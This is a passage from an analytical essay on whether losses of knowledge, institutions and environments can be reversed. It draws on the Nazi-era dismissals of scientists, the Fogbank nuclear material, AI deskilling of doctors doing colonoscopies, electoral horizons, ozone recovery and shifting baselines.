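The shortage of scientists was temporary, because their number in German and Austrian universities grew enormously after the war, much as newcomers repopulated the bombed cities. Smaller departments explain only part of the lost output. The dismissed scientists themselves wrote only 1,181 top-journal papers, so most of the loss must have come from lower output by later scientists.

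Waldinger found that the quality of new hires fell permanently, especially in departments that had lost very good scientists. Losing a scientist from the top 5% reduced a department's long-run output by 0.7 to 1.6 standard deviations, compared with about 0.2 for losing any scientist. In the published version of the paper, Waldinger (2016) concludes that stars matter so much because they attract other successful scientists. After a star left, a promising young physicist who might have applied to the department went elsewhere, and the department hired somebody weaker. Ten years later, that weaker hire was less likely to attract strong applicants.

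So some people in Germany probably still understood modern physics. Students there could still read the papers, but they could no longer learn from many of the people who had written them. Most of the dismissed scientists emigrated, and the majority found posts at foreign universities, mainly in the United States, Britain, Turkey, Palestine and Switzerland, so most of their knowledge remained within physics even though their former departments lost it.

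The comparison can't separate the effect of lost knowledge from the effects of lost reputation and the emigrants' good reasons for staying away. Ordinary hiring did not repair the loss in almost fifty years, but this doesn't show that a serious attempt at recovery would have failed. If star scientists attract other good ones, a government might have done best to spend heavily on bringing a few stars to each damaged department.

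### Could nuclear weapons be uninvented?

MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995; also a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*) argue that, contrary to common belief, nuclear weapons might be uninvented. Too much of the physics is in print for anyone to withdraw it, but they argue that designing and making a bomb also takes tacit knowledge, the judgement and manual skill that people acquire by trial and error. If everyone stopped this work for long enough, perhaps two generations, these skills might vanish. A later government could still build a bomb, but it would have to reinvent it, even with the old diagrams.

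The Manhattan Project is good evidence that knowing the physics was not enough to build an atomic bomb. Physicists had the basic idea of the bomb by early 1943, and Eugene Wigner, a future Nobel laureate, thought the rest would be easy once they had the plutonium. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory provided for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had a technical staff of around 3,000. Even the simplest design, which fires one piece of uranium into another, needed a gun fast enough to work and light enough for a bomber to carry. No army or navy made such a gun, so the laboratory had to design its own.

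Scientists in later programmes already knew that a bomb would work. The Soviet and British programmes began by trying to reproduce an American design, but MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that they still had to reinvent much of it. Iraq searched the published literature thoroughly and bought furnaces, presses and high-speed cameras from Western companies, but it still had no bomb after about fifteen years, when the Gulf War came in 1991. Its designers lacked experience, and they were considering a core so close to exploding by itself that one inspector thought it would be dangerous to be nearby if it fell off a desk. But Iraq also lacked enough fissile material, partly because Israel had bombed its reactor in 1981, so its failure isn't a clean test of how much tacit knowledge matters.

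MacKenzie and Spinardi concede three things that would make reinvention easier:

- Everyone now knows that a bomb is possible, and roughly which designs work.
- Civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives would keep some of the relevant skills alive.
- A government or terrorist group that wanted only a crude bomb might be able to skip much of the work that past programmes did.

Mayhew and colleagues take the opposing view that eliminating this knowledge is "virtually impossible" and that a determined government can always rearm. They agree that expertise would fade as people died, which would slow a government down and might leave it with a more primitive weapon. Ritchie includes the erosion of tacit knowledge in the "unmaking" of a weapons complex, but only alongside the removal of its materials and institutions.

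Both sides think that skills can lapse and that a government could recreate them with enough effort, so they disagree less than the word "uninvent" suggests. MacKenzie and Spinardi stress that the effort would take time, during which other countries might notice, while Mayhew and colleagues stress that it could succeed, so inspectors could never stop watching.

Losing tacit knowledge usually makes restoration slower and more expensive, but not impossible. Whether the loss is practically irreversible depends on how much people want to restore what was lost. A government that fears invasion may pay thousands of scientists to reinvent a bomb, but few people would pay that much to recover an old way of making glass.

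### Remaking Fogbank

The United States unintentionally ran a small test of this argument with Fogbank, the code name for a secret material in some of its nuclear warheads. Outside experts think it is an ultralight solid that sits between the two stages of a hydrogen bomb. The government stopped making Fogbank after finishing the last W76 submarine warhead in 1989 and later dismantled the factory. In 2000 it decided to refurbish the W76, which meant making Fogbank again.

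The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which looks after the warheads, had kept few records of the process and that almost all the staff who knew it had retired or left. The NNSA planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and spend at least two years relearning the process, but the factory opened about a year late. In March 2007 the final batches had problems, and an emergency effort called "Code Blue" failed to fix them in time. The first refurbished warhead was ready in September 2008, a year behind schedule.

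TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* recounts an article in a Los Alamos journal that says staff reconstructed the process for making Fogbank from historical records. Their version removed an impurity that the warhead needed, so they had to change the process to keep it in. The records apparently didn't show that the impurity mattered. The original workers may not have known either, in which case interviewing them all before they retired might not have helped.

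NNSA denied having forgotten how to make Fogbank. In answers reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), it blamed the ordinary difficulties of starting a complex process, but conceded that losing experienced staff had made the work harder. The Center argued that the GAO report showed terrible management rather than a lack of expertise. *Curating the Stockpile*, by the disarmament group NukeWatch, concludes that the government only had to give the work some emphasis. It notes that others had used the Fogbank delay to argue for designing new warheads. Both disarmament campaigners and supporters of new warheads therefore had a reason to interpret the delay in their favor.

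Mismanagement clearly made things worse. The agency temporarily stopped work at a small pilot plant to pay for other programmes, and the manager of the W76 programme had no authority over the new factory. But some of the mismanagement happened because the agency didn't realise what it had lost. The loss of tacit knowledge is easy to overlook because the knowledge was never written down. In 2000 the agency dropped the idea of a substitute material because it had made Fogbank before and was confident it could do so again. In its own review of an earlier warhead programme, it had warned against this assumption.

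The Fogbank case supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's claim that records may not be enough, even after a gap of only about ten years. But the United States did recover the ability to make Fogbank. The problems cost $69 million, about 2% of what the agency then expected the W76 refurbishment to cost. Of this, $22 million was spent on fixing production and $23 million on developing a substitute. The other $24 million kept a warhead assembly plant on standby and maintained its technicians' skills.

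The conditions for remaking Fogbank were also unusually good, because the pilot plant had survived, existing warheads still contained the original material, and the Navy strongly preferred Fogbank to a substitute. The case is therefore weak evidence about what would happen after two generations, or to a skill with no powerful customer. Weapons laboratories now work more deliberately to keep what they know. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2026), for example, devoted an issue of its magazine to preserving, protecting and sharing knowledge.

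### Do doctors lose skills when they use AI?

AI could weaken tacit knowledge even if factories stay open and experts keep their jobs, because people may stop practising tasks that AI does for them. The best-known evidence concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In one randomised trial of 685 patients, an AI system that marked possible growths on the screen raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma from 40.4% to 54.8%.

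In 2025 researchers reported on Polish clinics that had begun using AI in some colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI before and after the clinics introduced it. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI's effects on doctors' reasoning, reports that the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

This would be a large decline, but the study had no comparison group of doctors who never used AI, and the patients or the workload might have changed at the same time. Sánchez treats such before-and-after comparisons as a reason for further research rather than proof. *Artificial Intelligence in FIT‐Positive Colonoscopy* (2026) also urges caution, while accepting that AI may change how doctors behave. Even if AI caused the decline, the doctors may just have become less attentive when it wasn't prompting them. Inattention is probably much easier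 to reverse than the loss of a skill.

A Norwegian trial gives some evidence on what happens when doctors stop using AI. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 examinations in each phase. The trial counted examinations that found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more, a slightly different measure from the Polish one.

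| Examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 mm | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps with AI. Their detection rate after they stopped using it looks higher than at the start, but the difference nearly disappears after adjusting for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors who did the fewest examinations in the last phase had found fewer polyps than average from the start. Pedersen and colleagues therefore found neither lost skill nor lasting improvement in either group.

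The trial doesn't rule out the Polish result. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error allows for a final rate from about 23% to 31%, so their rate could have declined almost as steeply as the one in Poland. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. An average over that whole phase would also hide the pattern most worth knowing about, a dip that lasted a few weeks and went away with practice. Neither study followed doctors who had relied on AI for ten or twenty years, so neither shows how quickly such doctors would regain a skill.

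### Who becomes the next expert

AI may affect beginners differently from experts, because beginners are still learning the skill. It could help them by showing them growths they would have missed. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who used AI in their initial training performed better in later colonoscopies than those who trained conventionally. But the study was retrospective and included only six doctors, so one or two talented trainees could account for much of the difference.

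AI could also discourage people from joining a training chain. Enrolment in US computer science programmes fell in 2026, possibly because students expect AI to take over entry-level coding jobs.

The drop in enrolment may be an early sign of the same problem as in the 1,000-member profession, where the number of trainees falls long before the number of experts does. But it is weak evidence so far. Students may be choosing other subjects for reasons unrelated to AI. Many programmers also learn outside these degrees, and a society may need fewer of them if AI writes most of the code. To show that the chain was failing, one would have to find that too few people were learning to do the work that still needs an expert, such as judging whether a critical system is safe. Enrolment figures don't measure that, and they may recover next year.

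### When the machine holds the knowledge

An AI system can hold some knowledge that used to be tacit. Nobody wrote down a complete set of rules for spotting a polyp, but a system can learn to do it from examples, and its owner can then easily copy the system. This weakens the older assumption that such know-how has to pass from person to person.

Preserving knowledge does not ensure that people can regain it. Sánchez describes a randomised trial in which doctors worked through difficult diagnoses, some with access to GPT-4, an AI model several generations older and much weaker than today's. Doctors with access scored 76%, those without scored 74%, and the model alone scored 92%. The trial is still a useful warning that people can have an excellent source of knowledge in front of them and get very little out of it.

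Someone also has to notice when the system goes wrong. Sánchez cites a system for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, that hospitals were already using when outside researchers tested it. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In another trial, wrong advice from an AI model misled even doctors trained to use AI. A clinic with no experts left, like the country with no radiologists, would be slow to catch such errors. It might also struggle to retrain the system for a new camera or a different group of patients, because someone reliable has to identify which new images show a growth.

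So the people who build, check and repair the system may become the ones who need a training chain. That could be worthwhile, because a few hundred specialists might maintain a skill that once required tens of thousands of doctors. But a smaller group is easier to lose, and it may work for a single company in another country.

AI may also let people restore a function without recovering the old knowledge. When NNSA first considered a substitute for Fogbank in 2000, its computer models weren't good enough to show that the new material would work. By 2007 the models had improved enough that the agency started developing one. More capable AI could help find substitutes for other lost processes. It would help least where the records lacked a crucial detail that people discovered only after making the product and finding that it didn't work, as happened with Fogbank's impurity.

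A profession can test how well its knowledge would survive by giving beginners the records and the AI system, but no access to an expert, and seeing whether they reach the old standard. It has to do this while it still has experts who can judge the result.

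## Restoration time compared with electoral and generational horizons

A society can have the money and the knowledge to restore something and still never finish, because the work takes longer than anyone will keep at it. The time criterion compares restoration time, counted from the start of serious work until the loss is undone, with three periods:

- An electoral term is usually four or five years. A restoration that takes longer needs the support of politicians who haven't yet taken office.
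- A working life is about 40 years. If restoration takes longer than this, the people who start it will retire before it ends, and most adults who suffered the loss will get little use out of the recovery.
- Living memory lasts about 80 years. After that, nobody working on the restoration has seen what they are trying to restore.

Electoral terms and generations matter most when restoration depends on repeated decisions to continue. Japan's bombed cities took 15 to 20 years to recover, or four or five electoral terms, but much of the rebuilding was private and didn't depend on each new government renewing a programme. Congress, by contrast, would have to fund a revived Office of Technology Assessment every year. A forecaster should therefore count the chances to cancel the work as well as the years it takes.

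### Political and ethical horizons

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change now judges irreversibility by comparing recovery time with a chosen "time scale of interest", rather than with the time the change took. In its fifth report, the panel set that time scale at centuries to millennia, which is far too long for most questions about institutions.

Buhr and colleagues found that two influential studies of climate tipping points distinguish a "political time horizon" of decades, and less than a century, from an "ethical time horizon" of 1,000 or 10,000 years. Roughly, the first is the period a society could reasonably make decisions about, and the second is the period it should care about. Even the political horizon is long compared with an electoral term, since a century contains 25 four-year terms. Buhr and colleagues add that researchers and managers may need to use "reversible"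 differently, because researchers consider centuries while managers consider years and decades.

### Why governments drop long projects

Suppose restoring a country's wetlands costs 10 units a year for 24 years and then brings benefits worth 30 units a year. Over a century, the benefits far exceed the costs. But the government that starts the work spends 40 units in its first four-year term and has no benefits to show voters at the next election. The next five governments face much the same choice, and any of them can stop the work and spend the money on something people will notice sooner. Boston (2014), in *Governing for the Future*, points out that even the most far-sighted leaders can't bind their successors.

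Voters seem to encourage this behaviour. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared US federal spending on relief, which helps people after a disaster, with spending on preparedness, such as flood defences, which limits the damage in advance. They combined county records of spending and damage with the results of the five presidential elections from 1988 to 2004.

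An extra dollar spent on preparedness prevented an estimated $7.37 of damage within one election cycle, and about $15 in total. Yet from 1985 to 2004 the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and only $195 million on preparedness. Preparedness spending won no detectable votes, whereas the president's party gained about 0.77 percentage points where relief rose from $1 to $10 per person. In a separate national calculation, Healy and Malhotra estimated that a 1% rise in relief spending won one extra vote for roughly every $27,000.

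Despite the paper's title, shortsightedness probably doesn't explain why voters failed to reward preparedness. They didn't reward it even when a project started and finished within one presidential term, and the results were similar when Healy and Malhotra looked only at spending in the year before an election. They did reward money paid directly to individuals, such as compensation for a farmer's lost crops, but relief that helped a whole community, such as grants for clearing debris, won no detectable votes.

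Most restorations also help a whole community, so voters may not reward even a quick one. Cutting a restoration from 24 years to four would remove five chances to cancel it, but might not make it popular. Voters may still support restoration more readily than preparedness, because they can see a reopened railway but not the flood damage that a levee prevented.

Later research is more encouraging about voters. The 2035 Initiative's *Voters care about disaster preparedness just as much as relief* summarises 2022 work by Anderson, DeLeo and Taylor, who found that voters want more money for both preparedness and relief, while legislators remain more willing to fund relief. According to WashU's *Preparation versus relief* (2021), people oppose preparedness spending because they lack information about its advantages, rather than experience with disasters. These findings don't contradict the election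 results, since people can support a policy without changing their vote over it. But they suggest that some politicians give up on long projects that voters would have tolerated.

### When governments accept early costs

Governments sometimes impose costs now for benefits decades later. To find out when they do, the political scientist Alan Jacobs studied pension policy in four countries. His book *Governing for the Long Term* identifies three hurdles, which Boston restates as conditions. Politicians need to be fairly safe from losing the next election. They need to agree that the policy will bring long-term benefits. And the well-organised groups that would bear the costs need to find the investment acceptable, given their alternatives.

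The third condition can matter more than the first. *The Politics of When* (Jacobs, 2008) compares how the United States and Britain responded to the rising cost of pensions. A 1977 US law imposed costs of more than 0.4% of GDP a year in its first four years, mostly through taxes, so that contributions wouldn't have to rise again until 2029. A 1983 law imposed more than half a percent of GDP in tax rises and benefit cuts in the years to 1989, and forecasters expected it to keep the system solvent until 2060. Britain's 1986 reform mainly cut the benefits of future pensioners, and the cuts to its earnings-related pension took full effect only in 2010.

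This is the reverse of what we would expect if electoral safety led governments to impose early costs. Margaret Thatcher had a large, disciplined majority and could have imposed them, while power in Washington was divided. Jacobs argues that organised groups pay more attention to the distant future than voters do, but would rather shift a long-term problem onto others than pay to solve it. They accept early costs when political institutions make it hard to shift the problem.

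Two countries are a small sample, and the American investments didn't work as well as planned. Congress had to revisit the problem only six years after the 1977 law, and official forecasts now project that the system's reserves will run out in the early 2030s. Still, the argument fits some evidence from climate policy. *Institutions, climate change, and the foundations of long-term policymaking* finds that proportional electoral rules help rich democracies act by making politicians safer from electoral defeat. Formal bargaining between industry and the state also helps, because it lets governments compensate the losers. A restoration is therefore more likely to last if the groups that pay for it can't shift the cost to others and don't feel cheated.

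### The chance of surviving six terms

A 24-year programme has to survive six four-year terms. If it has an 80% chance of surviving each one, its chance of surviving all six is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. At 95% per term, the chance is about 74%. For an even chance of finishing, the programme needs about an 89% chance of surviving each term.

| Chance of surviving each term | 8 years | 24 years | 40 years | 80 years |
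|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 26% | 11% | 1% |
| 90% | 81% | 53% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% | 90% | 74% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% | 98% | 94% | 90% | 82% |

So a long restoration can very probably fail even if every single government is likely to support it.

Multiplying the chances like this assumes that the terms are independent, so that a programme that has survived one term is no more likely to survive the next. That is rarely true. Suppose half of all programmes are sturdy, with a 95% chance of surviving each term, and half are fragile, with a 65% chance. On average, 80% survive the first term, as before. But about 41% survive all six, rather than 26%, because most of the programmes left after the first few terms are sturdy. A programme that has already lasted three terms is therefore more likely to survive its next term than a new one is to survive its first.

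Dependence can also make things worse. Suppose two parties alternate in office, and one always keeps the programme while the other has a 40% chance of cancelling it each term it governs. The programme's average chance of surviving a term is still 80%, but its chance of surviving the three hostile terms it faces is only about 22%.

The chance may also change as the work proceeds. In the wetlands example, the sixth government can secure the whole benefit for 40 units, while the second would have to rely on four more governments to finish. A later government can also restart a cancelled programme, though staff may have left and costs may have grown. The simple calculation is a reasonable starting point, but a forecaster who knows which party opposes a programme, or how close it is to completion, should adjust it.

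### How the ozone treaty has lasted

The ozone layer absorbs ultraviolet radiation that can cause skin cancer. In the 1987 Montreal Protocol, governments agreed to phase out chemicals that destroy ozone, including the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once common in refrigerators and spray cans. They have phased out nearly 99% of the banned substances, according to Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) expects ozone to return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

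The last of those dates is 79 years after the protocol was signed, or about 20 four-year terms. If an effort had an 80% chance of surviving each term, it would have roughly a 1% chance of lasting that long. The protocol has lasted 39 years so far, and every country has joined. We can't infer how often such efforts fail from one success, especially one that is famous for succeeding, but it gives some idea of what keeps a long restoration going.

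Cheap substitutes helped a lot, because people didn't have to give up refrigerators. Manufacturers replaced CFCs with less harmful HCFCs, and later with HFCs, which don't deplete ozone. HFCs turned out to be powerful greenhouse gases, so in 2016 governments adopted the Kigali Amendment to phase those down too. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) describes how governments have repeatedly adjusted the treaty, guided by continuous monitoring of ozone.

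The ozone layer also largely repairs itself once people stop damaging it, so legislators do not have to approve a repair budget every year until 2066. Inaction would end the wetlands programme, but it mostly helps the ozone layer recover, because a government that wanted to go back to CFCs would have to revive an industry that companies had already abandoned.

Ozone recovery also brings benefits before it is complete, since a partly recovered layer already blocks more radiation. And because the commitment is a treaty, a new government can withdraw only its own country, and the other parties will see it do so.

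Independent scientists have helped governments judge progress, which is difficult because the ozone hole varies from year to year. The 2025 Antarctic ozone hole was one of the five weakest since 1992, with a peak loss more than 25% below the 1990–2010 average (WMO, 2026). The 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. A politician who had promised steady improvement would have seemed wrong. But NOAA (2026), the US agency for weather and oceans, explained that an unusually strong polar vortex had enlarged the hole, and that it would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger with the chemical levels of 2000. Recovery was still on track. Hundreds of experts also contribute to a full assessment every four years. The latest is due at the end of the year, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

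It is hard to say which of these mattered most, since they all occurred together. Climate change is a rough comparison because it also has treaties with almost universal membership and regular scientific assessments, but governments have made much slower progress on it. For a long time fossil fuels had no cheap substitute, which suggests that treaties and experts are not enough when costs stay high.

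Even the ozone recovery could slip. The protocol doesn't restrict ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as feedstocks, meaning ingredients for making other chemicals. Negotiators assumed that only about 0.5% would escape and that use would decline. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, put the share at about 3.6%, and found that feedstock use rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024. At current rates, this could delay recovery at middle latitudes by six to eleven years, to about 2073. (That date implies about 2066 without the delay, much later than WMO's 2040 for most of the world, so the two forecasts probably measure recovery differently.)

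The loophole is at least visible, because governments have to report their feedstock production and use every year, as Reimann and colleagues note. Losing ozone measurements could be more serious, because it would be much harder to tell whether a bad year was a temporary setback or a sign that the treaty was failing. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports a WMO warning that the ability to track the long-term recovery is disappearing.

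### Which horizon should count

If restoring a fishery takes 30 years, eight successive governments with four-year terms would have to support the work. A fisher who is 25 when it starts could use the restored fishery for about ten years before retiring at 65, while one who is 50 would retire before it was restored. Over a thousand years, a 30-year gap looks minor. The right horizon therefore depends on what somebody wants to know.

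Calling a loss practically irreversible is a forecast about whether people will undo it, so the political horizon should count most. That horizon is best estimated for the particular restoration effort rather than taken from the electoral calendar. An unpopular item in an annual budget may have a horizon of a year or two, while the ozone treaty has already lasted nearly four decades. A working life or a lifetime is the better measure for judging whether recovery would come in time for the people who suffered the loss. German children who missed school during the war, for example, got little from a new school ten years later.

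The ethical horizon is useful for adding up harm, but it can mislead people about recovery, because almost any loss looks reversible over a long enough horizon. Buhr and colleagues give the example of calling glacier melt reversible on geological timescales. Anyone who says this implicitly treats species that die out in the meantime as dispensable. Someone who cares about the next thousand years should count all the harm in that period, including what people suffer while they wait for recovery.

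A forecast that politicians will abandon a long restoration doesn't excuse them for doing so, and it can help supporters see that they need a treaty, an independent body or a faster plan. This is a reply to the objection that the political horizon lets impatient politicians decide what is irreversible, since every long restoration would be hopeless by definition if they abandoned everything after four years. Buhr and colleagues argue that societies should debate the relevant horizon democratically, which makes sense for deciding how long people ought to be willing to work or wait. But how long governments actually persist is a question of fact, best judged from what they have done before.

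### Does fast AI progress shorten the window?

Fast AI progress could leave less time to start a restoration even if the restoration takes just as long. Suppose it takes ten years to train radiologists to read scans without AI, and the trainees need experts to teach them throughout. If the last experts will retire in 30 years, training has to start within 20. With elections every four years, voters have about five in which to demand it. But if AI improves so quickly that hospitals dismiss the last experts after 12 years, training has to start within two, and there is only about an even chance that an election will fall in that time.

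Rapid progress also makes it harder to satisfy Jacobs's condition that politicians agree on the long-term benefits. A health minister considering a 24-year training programme in 2026 has to guess whether anybody will want unaided radiologists in 2050. If the technology changes every few months, the minister can always find a reason to wait, and may turn down a worthwhile programme.

The window may not shrink this much. The deadline depends on how fast hospitals replace people, and they may do this much more slowly than AI improves, especially if the law requires a doctor to sign off on each scan. AI might also make restoration faster. If better tutoring cut the training from ten years to three, the deadline in the example would move from year two to year nine.

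Waiting for better tutors is risky because the experts will be gone if the tutors don't improve enough. It is safer to pay a small group of radiologists to keep practising and teaching. If they stayed until year 20, a country that still needed ten years for training could wait until year 10 to decide, and would hold at least two elections before then.

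## When people stop missing what was lost

A restoration that takes decades needs people who keep wanting the result, and they can stop wanting it in two ways. One is a shifting baseline, in which people's idea of what is normal has changed, so they no longer know that things were better. The other is an adaptive preference, in which people may know that things were better but no longer want the earlier state, because they have adjusted their wants to what is available.

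A teenager who has only known a polluted river may think rivers are always brown. She has a shifted baseline, and an old photograph of the river when it was clean enough to swim in might change her mind. Her grandfather remembers swimming there, so the photograph won't tell him anything new, but he says he prefers the indoor pool. It is hard to tell whether he has talked himself out of wanting something he can't have or simply likes warm water better.

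### How baselines shift

In a one-page essay in 1995, Daniel Pauly argued that his fellow fisheries scientists treat the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal and measure any decline from there. The next generation starts work when there are fewer fish and treats that smaller stock as normal. If a stock shrinks by 20% during each career, after four careers it is about 41% of its original size, but no scientist has seen it fall by more than a fifth.

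H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries official, noticed the pattern before Pauly did. In 1903 he examined fishers' answers about whether the supply of Murray cod was falling and found that they changed gradually from the youngest fishers to the oldest (Alleway, Klein and colleagues, 2023, *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*).

*Addressing environmental misperceptions for nature recovery* (Gao, zu Ermgassen and colleagues, 2025) follows earlier work by Papworth and colleagues in separating generational amnesia from personal amnesia. In generational amnesia, younger people never experienced the earlier conditions and older people don't pass on what they know. In personal amnesia, people who did experience those conditions come to believe that things were always as they are now. The difference matters for restoration because older people who remember the earlier conditions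 could still correct the young, but personal amnesia may leave nobody who remembers, even while many who experienced those conditions are alive.

Shifting baselines may also feed on themselves. Soga and Gaston (2018), in *Shifting baseline syndrome*, propose three feedback loops:

- People who think little has changed have less reason to prevent further damage.
- People who grew up in a degraded environment come to see it as healthy, which affects what they are willing to conserve or restore.
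- Officials who set targets from recent data can meet them easily, feel satisfied and stop.

Each loop leaves the environment worse for the next generation, whose baseline is then lower still. The Dogger Bank in the North Sea illustrates the loop involving conservation targets. People were exploiting it before the sixteenth century and its fish have declined for a long time, but Soga and Gaston report that officials based its targets only on present-day data. The loops are a plausible proposal for how the process works, but they don't show how strong it is.

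Restoration can look wrong to people with a shifted baseline. Alleway and colleagues note that when a species recovers after a long absence, people sometimes regard it as invasive or too common.

### How good the evidence is

In a Yorkshire village, Papworth and colleagues found that younger residents were less aware than older ones of how the numbers of common birds had changed over 20 years. The age gap was wider among fishers in the upper Gulf of California, where fishery resources had fallen by at least 60% in 50 years. Young fishers there named only about a quarter as many depleted species and fishing sites as old fishers did.

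Soga and Gaston (2024), in *Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome*, gathered 73 studies of this kind, containing 77 measures of how people perceive change. Older people had the higher baseline in 55 measures and younger people in nine, while 13 were unclear. Soga and Gaston report that older people had the higher baseline in 86% of measures, but this excludes the unclear results, and the share is 71% when they are included.

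The review has some serious weaknesses, most of which Soga and Gaston point out. Counting results this way gives a tiny survey the same weight as a large one and ignores how big the difference was. Every study compared people of different ages at a single time rather than following the same people as they aged. Older people might also remember the past as better than it was, and most of the studies had no detailed historical data to check their memories against. About 80% of the measures came from fishers, farmers and others in similar work. Researchers who found no effect of age may not have published their results.

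*Investigating the implications of shifting baseline syndrome on conservation* (Jones, Turvey and colleagues, 2020) compared 330 people's beliefs about ten British bird species with long-term biological records. Older people's beliefs fitted the records better. Older people were also more likely to see a need for action on three declining species, which is some evidence that a shifted baseline reduces people's demand for restoration as well as their knowledge.

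But baselines don't shift for everyone. For *Is there evidence of shifting baseline syndrome* (2021), Jones, Turvey and Papworth interviewed 44 people who manage or monitor birds in England. Those with less experience didn't differ significantly from the others in their views of current, past and ideal bird numbers. A larger sample might have shown a difference, but probably one too small to matter. These people work with bird counts, so they may rely less on memory than the public does.

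Gao and colleagues surveyed 1,018 people about a new district of Harbin, in north-eastern China, where nature had declined and then partly recovered. According to official figures, the number of fish species in the river fell from 79 in the 1970s to 34 in 2000, then rose to 64 by 2020. Most people judged the changes correctly. How long people had known the place predicted their knowledge of it, but their age did not. People who got their information from state-run television knew less about earlier conditions.

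Baselines do seem to shift, but contact with the thing being lost and access to good data can prevent it. Nearly all of this evidence concerns nature, and institutions may be different. Few people now in Congress are likely to have worked with the Office of Technology Assessment, and people have already cited its long absence as a reason not to revive it. This looks a lot like a shifted baseline, but evidence about birds and fish can't establish that it is one.

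### Getting used to something that still hurts

Baselines can also shift much faster than one generation replaces another. In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) studied 2.18 billion Twitter posts from the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. For each county and week of the year, they compared the temperature with the local average for 1981–1990 and counted the posts that mentioned the weather.

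People posted more about the weather when a cold week was unusually cold, or a hot and humid week unusually hot. But they lost interest if the same thing kept happening. Once a county had been colder than its old average at that time of year for more than five years in a row, another such week drew no extra posts. Moore and colleagues estimate that people judge the weather against what they experienced two to eight years earlier, especially two to four years earlier.

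People may have stopped commenting on the temperatures because they had adapted, for instance by buying warmer coats or air conditioners, or because the temperatures bothered them as much as ever but no longer surprised them. To find out which, Moore and colleagues measured the mood of posts that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures made these posts more negative, and mood did not improve even after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. This suggests normalisation without adaptation, in which people come to expect the extremes but don't get better at coping with them.

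Words in a post are a rough guide to how someone feels, and the results for hot weather are less precise than those for cold. Moore and colleagues also studied ordinary temperatures rather than floods or wildfires, which may be harder to get used to. Still, this is good evidence that people can stop talking about something while it keeps harming them. An official who relied on complaints would think the problem had gone away after about five years, roughly one electoral term.

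A baseline that moves this quickly can hide a large change. If temperatures rose by 0.05°C a year and people compared each year with the one five years before, every year would seem only 0.25°C too warm, even after 80 years, when the total rise was 4°C. Moore and colleagues got a similar result when they applied their estimates to a high-emissions climate projection. On average, Americans would find about a quarter of the years this century cooler than they expected.

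### The fox and the grapes

In Aesop's fable, a fox who can't reach some grapes decides that they are sour. The philosopher Jon Elster used the story in *Sour Grapes* (1983) to explain adaptive preferences. The fox's taste has changed because he can't reach the grapes, but he doesn't realise that this is why. Elster contrasted this with deliberately training oneself to want something else, as a runner with a bad knee might learn to enjoy swimming.

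Elster argued against judging a society only by how well it satisfies people's wants. By that standard, keeping grapes from the fox in the fable does no harm, because the fox no longer wants any. A government could then do as well by lowering people's hopes as by improving their lives.

He also distinguished adaptation from learning. Suppose someone moves from the country to a city and comes to prefer city life. If they prefer the country again as soon as they move back, they were probably just adapting to wherever they lived. If they still prefer the city after trying both, they have probably learned something about what suits them. Because an adaptive preference may reverse when the lost option returns, a lack of demand before a restoration is weak evidence for forecasting how much people would value it afterwards.

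The economist Amartya Sen applied the idea to poverty. One of his examples is a survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half of the widowers described themselves as ill or in indifferent health, but only 2.5% of the widows did, although widows were among the most deprived people in Bengal. Sen concluded that we should look at what people are able to do and be, such as living a long and healthy life, and not only how satisfied they say they are.

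The philosopher Martha Nussbaum wrote about malnourished women in Andhra Pradesh, in southern India, whose village had no reliable clean water. They apparently didn't consider their situation unhealthy or unjust until a government programme gave them something to compare it with. Nussbaum counts this as adaptation, but it looks at least as much like a shifted baseline, since information seems to have changed the women's minds.

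The standard objection is that the idea is paternalistic. An official who dislikes what people want can always claim that they would want something else if they weren't so used to their circumstances. For example, many disabled people say that their lives are good, and the philosopher Elizabeth Barnes has argued that others are too quick to dismiss this as adaptation.

Serene Khader, another philosopher, argues that outsiders often misread reasonable bargains as adaptive preferences. A woman may give her husband the best food because she knows that she and her children depend on his goodwill, not because she thinks she deserves less. She might eat more if she could do so without losing that goodwill. Khader limits the idea to preferences that conflict with basic flourishing, formed in bad conditions and would probably change in better ones. Even then, she thinks outsiders who suspect an adaptive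 preference should talk with the people concerned rather than overrule them.

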